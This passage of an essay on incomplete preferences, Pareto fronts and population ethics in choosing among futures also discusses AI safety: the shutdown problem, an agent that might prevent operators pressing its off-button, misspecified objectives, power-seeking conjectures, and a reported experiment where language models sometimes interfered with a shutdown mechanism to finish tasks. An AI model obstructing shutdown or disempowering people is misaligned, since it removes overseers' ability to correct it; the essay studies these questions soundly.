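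Suppose welfare has a weight of 0.6 and self-government 0.4, and one future outranks another if the objectives on which it does better have a combined weight of at least 0.6, unless a deficit of 5 points or more on either objective vetoes it. A then outranks B, because it has more welfare and its deficit in self-government is only 3. B outranks C for the same reason, with a deficit of 4. But A and C are incomparable. A doesn't outrank C because its deficit of 7 triggers the veto, and C doesn't outrank A because self-government has a weight of only 0.4.

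This relation passes the same tests as the admissible weights. Raising A's self-government to 1.5 leaves A and C incomparable, and raising it to 3.5 makes A preferred. Later versions of ELECTRE also ignore very small differences, so they would label two nearly identical futures indifferent. An engineer could run such a method on a finished front and get separate labels for preference, indifference and incomparability. Wang's conclusion that no later step can draw the distinction is therefore too strong, unless we count only optimization steps.

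Still, Roy's "incomparable" doesn't mean quite what Wang needs. In the example, A is preferred to B and B to C, yet A and C are incomparable. With permissible rankings, A would have to be better than C. Roy also used the word broadly, for any pair without clear and positive reasons for one of the other relations, possibly because information is missing. And the result depends on a veto level that someone has to set. With a veto at 8 points instead of 5, A would be preferred to C.

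Drago and colleagues' model learns from people's answers when to predict the label "incomparable", so nobody has to choose a veto. But it still treats incomparability as conflict between objectives. With the settings used earlier, it predicts that even someone who is exactly indifferent between A and C will label them incomparable.

Wang is sceptical about asking people directly to label outcomes as incommensurable. Few people know the concept, and they would have to distinguish it from indifference and uncertainty. Wang thinks that teaching a whole population to do this is hardly feasible, and that relying on a few experts would be undemocratic.

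People may not need the concept, though. Someone who can't choose between B and C could say how low B's self-government would have to fall before they preferred C, and how high it would have to rise before they preferred B. If they value the futures by weighted sums, answers of 2.4 and 5.5 imply a range of weights from about 0.45 to 0.65, while a single answer to both questions would imply an exact weight. Chang cites experiments by Messerli and Reuter in which people made judgments of the kind the small-improvement test requires. A person who was only unsure what the two futures would be like might give the same two answers. We could tell the difference by giving them more information about both futures and seeing whether the gap between their answers narrows.

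## Can an agent choose rationally without a complete ranking?

Suppose someone understands B and C as well as anyone could, still can't rank them, and has to choose one. They can't follow the usual advice to choose the best option, because they rank neither above the other.

### When nothing is best

Sen (2016), in *Reason and Justice*, calls an option optimal if it is at least as good as every alternative, which is what "best" normally means. An option is maximal if no alternative is better, which is a weaker condition. If two options are unranked against each other and both beat everything else, both are maximal and neither is optimal. With admissible weights from 0.45 to 0.65, for example, the three maximal futures are A, B and C, and none of them is optimal.

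Sen argues that a maximal option is good enough for a rational choice. He imagines Ashraf, who can stop a terrorist group either from destroying the historic city of Nineveh without killing anyone or from killing a thousand people elsewhere, but not both. Ashraf can rank many other pairs of outcomes, and would give up Nineveh if that were the only way to save all of Syria. But after thinking as hard as he can, he concludes that neither saving the city nor saving the people is at least as good as the other. He has finished comparing the two, so his reasoning is complete even though it hasn't produced a best option.

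Many people would save the thousand lives without much thought, so the example won't convince everyone. But Sen's general point doesn't depend on it. Anyone who says that Ashraf must keep thinking assumes that if one option isn't better than another, the other must be at least as good. Sen asks what supports that assumption. A complete ranking would make decisions easier, but that doesn't show that one exists.

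Insisting on the best option can leave an agent worse off, as in the story of Buridan's ass. A donkey stands between two haystacks, can't decide between them, and starves. Sen prefers a version in which one stack was probably better, though people often assume they were equally good. The donkey couldn't tell which was better, so in Sen's words it "died for the cause of 'optimal choice'". Either stack was better than starving, so the donkey had a good reason to eat, even though it had no reason to start with one stack over the other.

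Sen calls the donkey's kind of incompleteness tentative, because more information or thought might remove it. Ashraf's is assertive, since he has concluded that there is no ranking to find. Choosing a maximal option makes sense in both cases if the decision can't wait. If it can, waiting is one of the options, and someone whose incompleteness is tentative may do better to learn more first.

A partial ranking can still settle many comparisons. Sen suggests that Adam Smith would probably have left more room for markets in an ideal society than Mary Wollstonecraft, but that they could agree that ending slavery would make the world better. In our example, the same range of weights rules out D and E. It doesn't determine which of A, B and C to choose, and Sen accepts that reasoning alone can't.

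### Does a pick reveal a hidden ranking?

A sceptic might say that people who claim to have no ranking reveal one when they choose. If someone picks C, perhaps they preferred it all along.

A single choice is little evidence of how someone ranks the outcomes. If someone picks C from the five futures, a weighted sum could explain the choice with any weight on welfare from 0.40 to 7/13. Weights in that range can rank the other futures very differently. At 0.45, A comes last of the five, while at 0.53 it comes second. The product rule also selects C, and someone with no ranking might pick it by tossing a coin.

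If the person picks B instead, no weighted sum fits the choice, but the Chebyshev rule with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 does. For any point on a front, we can find a function that rises with both scores and ranks that point first. So we can't tell from one pick whether a person has a hidden ranking.

A pattern of picks tells us more. Suppose we offer someone the same pairs many times. They always choose A+, the version of A with slightly more self-government, over A. Between A and C they sometimes choose one and sometimes the other, and they do the same between A+ and C. By the small-improvement test, A and C aren't tied for them. Thornley, in *There are no coherence theorems*, uses the same test to tell indifference from what he calls a "preferential gap", where the person has no ranking of the two options. The fact that they always have to choose something doesn't tell us which of these attitudes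 they have. (Carelessness could also make their picks vary, so the test works best on someone whose other choices are steady.)

### Choosing one period at a time

Picking any maximal option is harmless for a single choice but can lead to a dominated total when choices add up. Suppose each of two periods offers a choice of (4,0), (0,4) or (1.5,1.5), with welfare first and self-government second as before. None of the three dominates another, so all are maximal. Someone who dislikes extremes might well take (1.5,1.5) both times, for a total of (3,3). But taking (4,0) in one period and (0,4) in the other gives (4,4), which is better on both objectives.

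The nine possible histories produce six different totals: (8,0), (5.5,1.5), (4,4), (3,3), (1.5,5.5) and (0,8). Only (3,3) is dominated, and it results only from taking the balanced option twice. Like B, the balanced option lies in a dent in the front. Alternating between the two extremes averages (2,2) per period, which fills the dent as a lottery would.

A complete ranking can lead to the same mistake. Someone who maximizes the product of the two scores in each period separately gets 2.25 from the balanced option and 0 from either extreme, so they also end up with (3,3). That total has a product of 9, while (4,4) has a product of 16. A weighted sum avoids the problem because maximizing it in each period also maximizes it for the total. Anyone who values the totals in another way, or who has no complete ranking of them, has to compare whole histories.

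They also have to do it early enough. After someone takes (1.5,1.5) in the first period, the totals still possible are (5.5,1.5), (3,3) and (1.5,5.5), and none of these dominates another. The history that beats (3,3) is no longer available, so a person who looks only at what is still possible would have no objection to taking the balanced option again.

All this assumes that only the totals matter. If the periods are different generations, alternating leaves one generation with plenty but no say in its own affairs, and the other with full control of its affairs but nothing to live on. We should then keep the four scores separate instead of adding them up. Alternating gives (4, 0, 0, 4), which doesn't dominate (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), so the balanced history is back on the Pareto front.

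### From A+ to C to A

Philosophers have turned this kind of mistake into an argument that rational preferences must be complete. They call it a money pump, because the person pays for something they could have kept for free. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) gives the example of an academic whose preferences run in a circle. He has an offer of a full professorship, but he prefers an assistant professorship with higher pay to the full professorship, an associate professorship to the assistant one, and the full professorship to the associate one. The dean charges him $20 for each swap, so after three swaps he has his original offer again and is $60 poorer.

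Someone whose preferences have gaps can trade their way to a worse outcome, even though those preferences don't run in a circle. Suppose they are due to get A+ (10,1.5) and can't rank either A+ or A (10,1) against C. If we offer them C in exchange for A+, they may accept, because neither is better. If we then offer them A in exchange for C, they may accept for the same reason. They have now given up half a point of self-government and gained nothing. Someone who was indifferent between A+ and C would have refused the second swap, because A is worse than A+ and so would also be worse than C.

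When the admissible weights run from 0.45 to 0.65, an agent can swap A+ for C and then C for A, and each swap looks like an improvement at some admissible weight. C beats A+ at 0.45, and A beats C at 0.65. But A+ beats A at every admissible weight, so no single weight favours both swaps.

As an argument for completeness, this isn't very strong. The person's preferences allow them to accept both swaps but never require it, and they could simply stop at C. Gustafsson concedes that a swindler couldn't rely on the scheme, and argues that a rational person who knew both offers in advance would refuse the first one. Swapping A+ for C can't lead to anything better than A+, and it might lead to A, which is worse. (He assumes throughout that people know what offers are coming, since losing out to someone who knows more than you do isn't irrational.)

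He then builds a longer scheme that exploits this caution. In terms of our futures, the person again starts with A+ and gets up to four offers. The process ends if they accept one, and they keep A+ if they refuse all four.

| Offer | Accepting gives | Refusing could lead to | What a cautious person does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (10, 1.25) | (10, 1) or (4, 8) | Accepts |
| 2 | A (10, 1) | C (4, 8) | Might do either |
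| 3 | C (4, 8) | (4, 7.5) or (10, 1.5) | Accepts |
| 4 | (4, 7.5) | A+ (10, 1.5) | Might do either |

We have to read the table from the bottom up. At the last offer, (4,7.5) and A+ are unranked, so the person might choose either. Refusing the third offer could therefore leave them with (4,7.5), which is worse than C, and couldn't leave them with anything better than C, so a cautious person accepts C. Refusing the second offer then leads to C, which is unranked with A, so again the person might choose either. Refusing the first offer could therefore lead to A, which is worse than (10,1.25), and couldn't lead to anything better than (10,1.25). The cautious person accepts the first offer and loses a quarter of a point of self-government, although they could have kept A+ by refusing all four offers.

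This time a cautious person has to accept the loss, so the argument is stronger. But the person may not need to be so cautious, because they will make the final choice themselves and could decide to keep A+ when the time comes.

### Refusing to go backwards

Thornley suggests a policy that does this. The agent never chooses anything worse than an option it has already turned down. An agent that has given up A+ for C will then refuse A, because A is worse than A+. In the longer scheme, an agent that turned down (10,1.25) will refuse A, and one that turned down C will refuse (4,7.5). An agent can also safely refuse every offer and keep A+. The policy works for the two periods too, provided we treat whole histories as the options, because an agent that has passed up (4,4) won't then choose (3,3).

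Thornley also shows that the policy never makes people act against their preferences, as long as their preferences are transitive and they know what is coming and plan for it. Suppose the policy ruled out one option because it was worse than something the person had turned down earlier, and the only alternative was worse still. By transitivity, the alternative would also be worse than the earlier option. Turning down the earlier option could then only have led to something worse, so someone who planned ahead wouldn't have done it.

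In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen reaches a similar result by having the agent choose among whole plans instead of single steps. The agent works out which plans are acceptable and picks one. Swapping A+ for C and then C for A isn't an acceptable plan, because it ends with A, and keeping A+ is better. Petersen wants agents that never follow a course of action that foreseeably leaves them worse off. The rule, Dynamic Strong Maximality, is named after a rule for single choices in Richard Bradley's *A Note on Incompleteness, Transitivity and Suzumura Consistency* (2015). Richard Bradley also denies that rational preferences must be complete. Seamus Bradley, in *Pick the sugar*, defends incomplete preferences over a series of choices with a puzzle about someone who can't compare a scuba-diving holiday with a safari.

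Gustafsson thinks that replies of this kind wrongly give weight to past choices. He holds that the rationality of a choice depends only on the options still available to the person. When the person holding C considers A, A+ is no longer available, so its loss is a sunk cost. Since A isn't worse than C, the person can rationally take A.

Gustafsson rejects two obvious objections to this argument. The first is that the person might prefer C to "A when I could have had A+". He replies that it's irrational to care, for its own sake, about having missed an option that is no longer available. The second is that a person who planned to stay with C should keep to that plan unless they prefer to abandon it. He grants that this would defeat his argument if it were a requirement of rationality, and that following it would never mean choosing against one's preferences. But he sees no reason to accept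 this requirement, since having made a plan isn't in itself a reason to follow it.

The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz has suggested that each swap might be rational even though making both is not. Gustafsson answers that people act one step at a time, so if no single step is irrational, they can't work out from a ban on the whole sequence when to act differently.

This is a difficulty for anyone who wants to prove that rationality demands the refusal policy, but Thornley doesn't need to prove that. He is arguing against a claim common in AI safety, that advanced AI systems will end up maximizing expected utility because any other agent would throw away things it values. He only has to show that an agent with incomplete preferences could avoid such losses, and an agent that follows the policy does avoid them. Gustafsson says the mistake was swapping A+ for C, not refusing A and staying with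 C. He thinks the swap was a mistake even if the person was certain they would then stay with C. That is hard to accept, because such a person ends up with C, which they don't consider worse than A+.

### What refusing costs

The policy makes people's choices depend on their history. Two people can have the same preferences and face the same choice between A and C, but if one of them once gave up A+, that person must refuse A while the other may take it. People who follow the policy therefore need a reliable memory, and we can't predict their choices from their preferences alone.

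The agent also has to look ahead, because the policy only rules out choosing something worse than an option they have already turned down. Suppose they can take A now, or wait and then choose between A+, which is better than A, and C. Taking A is a mistake, since they could have A+ by waiting, but the policy allows it because they haven't turned anything down yet. A commenter on *Why not subagents*, a post about incomplete preferences, makes this point about a similar policy called the Caprice Rule.

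A bigger problem is that refusals accumulate. Suppose someone gives up a version of A at (10,3) for C, which the weights from 0.45 to 0.65 allow. (10,3) ranks above both A and B at every weight in that range, so from then on they have to refuse A and B. They would refuse D and E anyway, because C is better than both. They now turn down all four alternatives to C, as if they had ranked C first from the start, although they still have no preference between C and either A or B.

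The policy can also forbid every available option. Suppose the same person unexpectedly loses C, and only B and E remain. Both are worse than (10,3), so the policy forbids both. Taking B would be sensible because it is better than E at every admissible weight. Thornley's guarantee doesn't cover this case because it assumes that people know in advance what they will be offered. Most people choosing a future wouldn't know that, so they would need an exception for surprises.

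In the discussion of Petersen's article, a critic argued that this kind of agent doesn't really have incomplete preferences, because it picks a plan at the start and then behaves as if its preferences were complete. Petersen replied that picking a plan doesn't change which plans the agent finds acceptable at the outset. Offered the same choice again, it might pick another, so anyone who inferred a ranking from its first pick could predict its next choice wrongly. That is a fair answer if the choice comes up again, but if the agent only chooses once, an observer couldn't tell whether its preferences were complete.

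The dispute matters because of the shutdown problem, which is how to build a capable AI system that doesn't try to control whether its operators switch it off. Thornley has proposed giving such a system preferential gaps between being switched off earlier and later, so that it has no reason to interfere with the shutdown button. If the system were merely indifferent, any small advantage to staying on would make it prefer to stay on. The critic worried that under Petersen's rule the system might pick a plan in which nobody presses the button, and then stop its operators from pressing it. Petersen agreed that incomplete preferences alone don't prevent this, and said that Thornley's proposal includes further conditions for that purpose.

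### Taking the sugar

So far, the person has known what each choice would bring. *Take the sugar* (Hare, 2010) was the first paper to set out a different problem, which chance creates for incomplete preferences. Suppose a coin toss has decided which of two sealed envelopes contains A and which contains C, and we don't know how it landed. Someone then adds half a point of self-government to whatever is in the right-hand envelope. Let C+ be C with this improvement.

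| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Left envelope | A (10, 1) | C (4, 8) |
| Right envelope | C+ (4, 8.5) | A+ (10, 1.5) |

Should someone who can't rank A and C, even after a small improvement to either, choose the right-hand envelope?

It seems obvious that the agent should choose the right envelope. Both envelopes offer an even chance of some version of A and an even chance of some version of C, but the versions on the right are better, and it shouldn't matter which side of the coin goes with which prize. *Stochastic Dominance for Incomplete Preferences* (Francis and Gustafsson 2025) and *Stochastic dominance and opaque sweetening* (Bader 2017) defend this answer by appealing to stochastic dominance, the principle that we should prefer a gamble if it gives us the same chances of getting things we prefer.

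The opposing answer is that either envelope is fine. The choice is between A and C+ if the coin landed heads, and between C and A+ if it landed tails, and neither pair is ranked. The person already knows that learning the result would leave them with no preference for the right-hand envelope, so it seems odd to say that they must prefer it now, when they have less information. Francis and Gustafsson name Schoenfield as a defender of a principle of this kind.

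One reply is that we can't always borrow the attitudes we would have with full information. Suppose we prefer A+ to A, and a fair coin decides the outcome of two gambles. One gives A+ on heads and A on tails, and the other gives A on heads and A+ on tails. We know we will prefer one of them once we see the coin, but before that we should be indifferent. Similarly, if we knew how a coin had landed, we would rather bet on the correct side than not bet, but if we don't know, not betting may be the only sensible choice.

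The opposing answer may also rest on the idea that if a coin landing on one side would lead to two unranked outcomes, that side has no bearing on the choice. Francis and Gustafsson show that this idea causes problems when there are three equally likely results.

| | Result 1 | Result 2 | Result 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble X | A+ | C | A |
| Gamble Y | A | A+ | C |
| Gamble Z | C | A | A+ |

If we ignore the unranked pairs, X beats Y because of result 1, Y beats Z because of result 2, and Z beats X because of result 3. These comparisons form a circle like the academic's, even though all three gambles give the same chances of A+, A and C.

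They propose comparing the envelopes on each objective separately instead. The left-hand envelope has 6 more points of welfare on heads and 6 fewer on tails, so the two envelopes are equal on average for welfare. The right-hand envelope has 7.5 more points of self-government on heads and 6.5 fewer on tails, so it is better by an average of half a point on that objective. The left-hand envelope is not better on average for either objective.

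This conclusion doesn't depend on averaging the scores, unlike the comparison that misled us about B and the lottery over A and C. Any utility function that rises with both scores puts A+ above A and C+ above C, so it gives the right-hand envelope a higher expected utility. Another of Francis and Gustafsson's examples is less secure because it does rely on averages. They compare a job paying $160,000 with 35 days' holiday and a coin toss between jobs offering $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The certain job offers more of both than the coin toss does on average ($150,000 and 30 days), and they say that someone could prefer it to the coin toss without preferring it to either of the other jobs. But, as they acknowledge, the averages are enough to justify that preference only if the person values money and holidays linearly.

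In *Hard Choices Made Harder*, Doody develops the puzzle into an impossibility result, showing that no decision theory for people with such preferences can satisfy a handful of plausible constraints at once. Which constraint seems easiest to give up may depend on why the person can't rank A and C. If they accept a range of weights, the puzzle is easy, because every weight in the range below 1 favours the right-hand envelope. It is harder for someone who thinks there is no fact about how A and C compare, since they can't point to any result of the coin toss that would make the right-hand envelope the better choice.

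## Can whole futures be compared in this way?

So far, each future has come with two undisputed scores. Anyone choosing among real futures would have to decide what to score and how to treat people who exist in some futures but not others. They would also have to forecast the scores, with little chance to correct a mistake.

### What the list leaves out

We dropped E at the start because C beats it on both welfare and self-government. Suppose people also care about cultural variety, and C scores 2 for it while E scores 6. C is now (4,8,2) and E is (3,7,6), so neither dominates the other and E is back on the front. E was already unranked against A, B and D, so their variety scores don't matter. In a weighted sum, E beats C whenever variety has more than a fifth of the total weight.

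If we score futures on many criteria, almost any future can be on the Pareto front, because even a bad one probably has more of something than the others do. But if we use only a few criteria, we may discard a future whose main merit we didn't score.

Leaving something off the list is more dangerous when an optimizer can shape the options. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with limited resources and several attributes that people value, so that raising one attribute eventually means lowering another. People give a robot an objective that covers only some of these attributes. If the robot settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends up at its lowest possible level, because otherwise the robot could lower an unlisted attribute a little further to raise a listed one.

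The same reasoning applies to a whole front. Suppose the squares of welfare, self-government and variety can't add up to more than 100, and the optimizer is given only the first two as objectives. A future at (7,7,1.4) is possible, but (7.07,7.07,0) scores higher on both objectives. For every future with any variety, there is another with none that scores higher on both, so no point on the front has any variety. People could choose any balance of welfare and self-government on this front, but they would never see that giving up only 0.07 points of each could gain them 1.4 points of variety.

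Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that, under two conditions, the robot eventually brings utility below any level we name. The first is that pushing the attributes far enough in any direction makes the world either impossible or undesirable. (Formally, for any utility level, the feasible states with at least that utility form a compact set.) The second is that some unlisted attribute can fall low enough for this to happen.

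One example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the squares of these four scores can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the system to maximize the two that are easiest to measure, revenue and engagement. The sum of all four scores rises at first, then levels off and falls below where it started. The same happens with any other pair.

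The loss from neglecting some attributes depends on how far they can fall. If none can go below zero, the best mix is 5 on each, for a total of 20. Maximizing revenue plus engagement gives about 7.1 on each of those and zero on the others, for a total of 14.1, which is less than a third lower. Our own scores can't go below zero either, but only because of how the scale is defined, and people might consider a world with no cultural variety ruined.

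One remedy is to make the robot hold every unlisted attribute constant, so that any gain on the listed ones is a real gain. But as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge, it is hard to protect many attributes that nobody has identified.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, ask how much a designer would have to tell a very capable agent about their preferences to make its objective safe. Their lower bound is

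information needed ≥ D / p.

Here p is the best chance the agent would have, averaged over the worlds it might be in, of bringing about any particular outcome it aimed for. D is larger when good outcomes are rarer. The designer needs a long list of good outcomes because any one of them may turn out to be unattainable. If D is 2 bits and p is one in a million, the bound is 2 million bits, or a quarter of a megabyte, which is easy to supply. Marklund and colleagues expect the bound to be vastly higher in practice, suggesting that describing a single outcome might take terabytes and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

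The proof assumes that the agent can learn nothing about the value of one outcome from the value of another. That is hard to accept for histories of the world, since people who would be happy in C would probably be happy in a history almost identical to C. Marklund and colleagues also prove a version in which outcomes come in clusters of equal value. They argue that clustering wouldn't help much, because similar outcomes tend to be attainable or unattainable together, but they support this only for an idealized case.

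They also find that random or simple behaviour is safe under their assumptions, because reaching the extreme outcomes takes great competence. Even a very crude objective can improve on the starting point if the agent's optimization is limited by the right amount.

An imperfect objective therefore doesn't always lead to disaster. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) distinguishes cases where maximizing a proxy also maximizes the true goal from cases where it minimizes it. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) attributes part of the difference to the size of the proxy's errors. As very large errors become more common relative to very large true values, further optimization becomes useless and then harmful, because the highest-scoring options are increasingly those with the largest errors.

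### How fast the front grows

Listing more objectives reduces the danger of omission, but it also makes the front larger. Suppose we draw n futures at random and score them on d objectives, with every score independent of the others. Let M(n,d) be the average number that nothing dominates. With one objective there is a single winner, so M(n,1) = 1. With more,

M(n,d) = M(1,d−1)/1 + M(2,d−1)/2 + … + M(n,d−1)/n.

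To see why, sort the futures from most to least welfare. Only futures above the kth can dominate it, because the rest have less welfare. So the kth future is on the front if none of the first k beats it on all the remaining d − 1 objectives. On average, M(k,d−1) of those k futures are undominated on these objectives, so the kth has a M(k,d−1)/k chance of being on the front. *Simple, efficient maxima-finding algorithms for multidimensional samples* (2009) has the same formula for points that arrive one at a time, where the order of arrival acts as the extra objective.

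| Number of objectives | Average number undominated out of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 5 | 157 |
| 10 | 765 |
| 20 | 999 |

Dominance eliminates more than 99% of the futures when there are two objectives, but only about one in a thousand when there are twenty. Ilienko and Jin (2026), in *Pareto points in growing dimensions*, prove that dominance nearly stops eliminating futures when the number of objectives reaches about 2.885 times the natural logarithm of the number of futures. That is roughly 20 objectives for a thousand futures, 40 for a million and 60 for a billion. At that point we should expect about one dominated future in the whole set, and each further objective halves that expected number.

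*What if we Increase the Number of Objectives?* (Allmendinger, Jaszkiewicz and colleagues, 2021) reports a similar pattern in artificial problems where each option is a string of ten yes-or-no choices. Fewer than 5% of the options were undominated with two objectives, about 50% with seven, and more than 99% with twenty.

Real objectives are seldom independent, and correlation can change these numbers a great deal. Allmendinger and colleagues explain that if d objectives are independent, one of two random options dominates the other with probability 1/2^(d−1), which is 1/2 for two objectives and 1/512 for ten. The probability is higher if the objectives tend to rise together and lower if they conflict. *Aggregate Skyline Join Queries* (2012) notes that, for database records, perfect correlation leaves one undominated record, while perfect anti-correlation leaves all of them undominated.

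Röglin (2020) reports in *Smoothed Analysis of Pareto Curves in Multiobjective Optimization* that in applications, fronts usually grow only moderately with the size of the problem, although nearly every kind of problem has worst cases where they grow exponentially. It isn't clear which a choice among futures would resemble. Wealth, health and knowledge have often risen together, which suggests a smaller front, but people's aims conflict in the hard choices, which suggests a larger one.

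When most options are undominated, engineers need some other way to rank them. *Techniques for Highly Multiobjective Optimisation* (Corne and Knowles, 2009) compared several methods on problems with 5 to 20 objectives. Simple variants of "average ranking", which ranks the options on each objective separately and combines the ranks, usually did best. But the ranks depend on which options are in the set. If we rank all five futures on welfare and self-government, C has the best average rank, at 2.5, and A, B and D each have 3. If we leave out E, which C dominates, the other four tie at 2.5.

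Suppose we make each person's welfare a separate objective. If the eight billion scores were independent, we would need about 2^(4 billion) random futures before we could expect to find one that was dominated. People's fortunes aren't independent, and a nuclear war, for example, would be bad for almost everyone. But dominance still wouldn't rule out a future with a nuclear war if one prisoner escaped in the chaos and lived better than in any other available future.

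Limiting the weights would help much more. Suppose we can measure everyone's welfare on a common scale, and nobody's welfare may count more than ten times as much as anyone else's. Then a change that lowers one person's welfare by a point and raises that of eleven others by a point each is an improvement under every allowed set of weights. But this requires a common scale, which we don't need when comparing outcomes by dominance.

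### Futures with different people in them

Comparing futures person by person also assumes that the same people live in each. How people live affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations A and C could have entirely different populations. People who exist only in A have no score in C, which makes "better for everyone" undefined.

We could give a score to not existing, but the result would depend on the score. Suppose Ann and Ben each have a welfare of 8 in two futures, and Cal exists only in the second, with a welfare of 1. The second future dominates the first if not existing counts as 0, but the first dominates the second if it counts as 2.

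Or we could score each future by totals or averages, so that it doesn't matter who the people are. That requires a way to compare populations of different sizes. *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment* (Eckersley, 2019) argues that no complete ranking of populations is acceptable, based on theorems by the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius. One shows that every complete ranking has at least one of six troubling implications. These include the Repugnant Conclusion and the "Sadistic Conclusion", the claim that adding a few horribly tortured people can be better than adding many people whose lives are worth living.

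A simpler theorem uses only four conditions, which we can illustrate with four populations.

| Population | Who is in it |
|---|---|
| P | A million people with a welfare of 90 |
| Q | The same million at 91, plus a very large number of people at 1 |
| R | As many people as in Q, all at 2 |
| S | As many people as in R, all at 3 |

Q is no worse than P, because it makes the existing people better off and adds lives that are worth living. R is at least as good as Q, if enough people gain from the equality. S is better than R, because everyone in S is better off. But P is at least as good as S, because some population with excellent lives is at least as good as any population, however large, with lives barely worth living. Each step seems reasonable, but together they form a cycle, so no complete ranking can satisfy all four.

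Eckersley concludes that an AI system making important decisions about people's lives should be able to leave some pairs unranked. He proves that at least two comparisons in such a circle must be unranked. If three of the steps above held firmly, they would imply that the fourth was false, so leaving only the fourth unranked wouldn't be enough.

He also considers a system that assigns probabilities to rankings. Each complete ranking violates at least one of the four conditions, so the probabilities of violating them must add up to at least 100%. At least one condition therefore has at least a 25% chance of being violated. For a circle of n steps, that minimum is 1/n.

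One response to the theorems is to fix an exchange rate between the competing aims, such as total and average well-being. Eckersley replies that a rate that looks sensible today could make the average almost irrelevant if technology allowed a much larger population. Training a system on people's choices doesn't avoid the problem either, because people's judgements about pairs of outcomes can be circular in the same way.

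A stronger objection is that we could give up one of the conditions. Some philosophers, for example, accept the Repugnant Conclusion and can then rank S above P. Eckersley's solution doesn't keep all four conditions either, because if P and S are unranked, P is no longer at least as good as S. He thinks this is less serious than ranking them the wrong way round, but he has to weaken two conditions, while his opponent rejects one.

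Eckersley's main reply is that building one of these disputed views into a powerful system would be irresponsible when philosophers are so uncertain and the public has reached no consensus. That is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't show that the populations are incommensurable. There could be a correct complete ranking that we don't know yet, as he allows when he uses probabilities.

It is also unclear what the system should do when it can't rank two options, which Eckersley calls the largest difficulty with this approach. He suggests that the system could do nothing, ask for supervision, choose at random, treat the options as equally good, look for a clearly better option, or do research to break the tie, but he doesn't think any of these is ideal.

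McCay's post *Apples, Oranges, and AGI* argues that incommensurable values may be an obstacle to AI safety. A commenter thinks the problem is worse, because every action has some chance of trading off incommensurable values, so anyone who took incommensurability seriously could never act. This follows only if people need a best option. On Sen's view, they can choose any maximal option, meaning one that no other option is better than.

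The commenter also argues that we should act as if values were commensurable, because that is the only case in which we have a reason to choose one option over another. But even if we assume that some complete ranking of P, Q, R and S is correct, we still have to decide which one, and the theorem shows that each has an unwelcome implication.

Eckersley has another reason for wanting uncertain objectives. He conjectures that a powerful agent with a certain, open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, since they might get in its way, and he compares this to totalitarian politics, which has often rested on moral certainty. He also conjectures that an uncertain agent will disempower others only if they threaten a wide range of objectives. He doesn't prove either conjecture, and the second is doubtful, because money and power would be useful to an agent whichever of several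 objectives turned out to be right.

### When the scores are forecasts

Even if everyone agreed on the objectives and on how to compare populations, they would still have to choose using forecasts. The options that look best tend to be those whose scores forecasters have overestimated. This effect is called the optimizer's curse, a name that *Optimizer's Information Criterion* (2023) attributes to Smith and Winkler (2006).

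Suppose two futures are equally good, and each forecast is independently equally likely to be one point too high or one point too low. If we pick the future with the higher forecast, that forecast is a point too high three times out of four, so we overestimate the future by half a point on average. The overestimate grows with the number of options. With a thousand equally good futures and independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of one point, the future with the highest forecast seems on average about 3.2 points better than it is.

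The same bias can affect every member of a front, because each is there partly for having a high forecast on something. *Dual-stage optimizer for systematic overestimation adjustment applied to multi-objective genetic algorithms* (2023) proposes a way to measure this bias in software that searches medical data for useful biomarkers. The method compares the apparent performance of the whole set of solutions on the training data with its performance on new data, which nobody has for a future that hasn't happened.

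Errors can also change which options people see. If forecasters overestimate both of E's scores by 1.5 points, E appears at (4.5,8.5) and seems to dominate C. People might then discard C, the better future, without considering it.

*Multiobjective Optimization under Uncertainties using Conditional Pareto Fronts* (2025) treats the front as uncertain. Each possible set of conditions has its own front, and engineers can ask how likely an option is to be on it. This would show whether C looks good under most assumptions or only a few, but repeating the search for many sets of conditions quickly requires too much computation. The method also can't account for conditions nobody has imagined.

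Engineers can usually recover from such mistakes by correcting the model and running the search again. The simulated liver policies harmed nobody, and officials can change a real policy if it goes badly. A civilization might not be able to undo its choice, and future A could be especially hard to leave because the people living in it decide almost nothing for themselves.

Whether people can change course may reverse the order of two options. Suppose one future has equal chances of being worth 9 or 1, and another is certain to be worth 6. If the choice is permanent, the uncertain future is worth 5 on average, so the safe one is better. If people can try the uncertain future and switch with little loss when it goes badly, they get either 9 or about 6, for an average of about 7.5. We could add reversibility to the list of objectives, but it matters mainly because the other scores may be wrong.

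In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, people can guarantee an improvement by regularly updating the robot's objective to cover the attributes that currently matter most to them, provided the robot doesn't waste resources or change the world too quickly for people to react. If the robot also holds the other attributes constant at each stage, and people choose which attributes to include in the right way, the process leads to the best possible state.

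The robot must also let people change its objective, which designers can't take for granted. Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Grok 4, sometimes interfered with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task. The experiment shows that a system can obstruct correction without anyone intending it to, although we can't infer from such a small test what a superintelligence would do.

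### What a rough front can still show

A defender of the method could grant most of this and reply that even an inaccurate front helps expose needless losses. If one plan leaves people with less welfare and less self-government than another, they should know that before they adopt it, even if both forecasts are rough.

*Generalization In Multi-Objective Machine Learning* (2022) gives some mathematical support for this by showing that, for every option on the true front, the estimated front contains one that isn't much worse on any objective. Suppose no forecast is wrong by more than ε. If a truly undominated future is missing from the estimated front, some future on that front must appear at least as good on every objective. The forecasts for both futures can be off by up to ε, so people who choose the one on the estimated front lose at most 2ε on each objective. With errors of slightly more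 than half a point, for example, E could displace C from the estimated front, and people who chose E would lose one point on each objective.

The guarantee in the other direction is weaker, because some options on the estimated front may be much worse than anything on the true front unless the front has a suitable shape. For example, a future with D's self-government score and no welfare would look undominated if forecasters overestimated its self-government by a tenth of a point. So a future isn't necessarily reasonable just because it is on the front.

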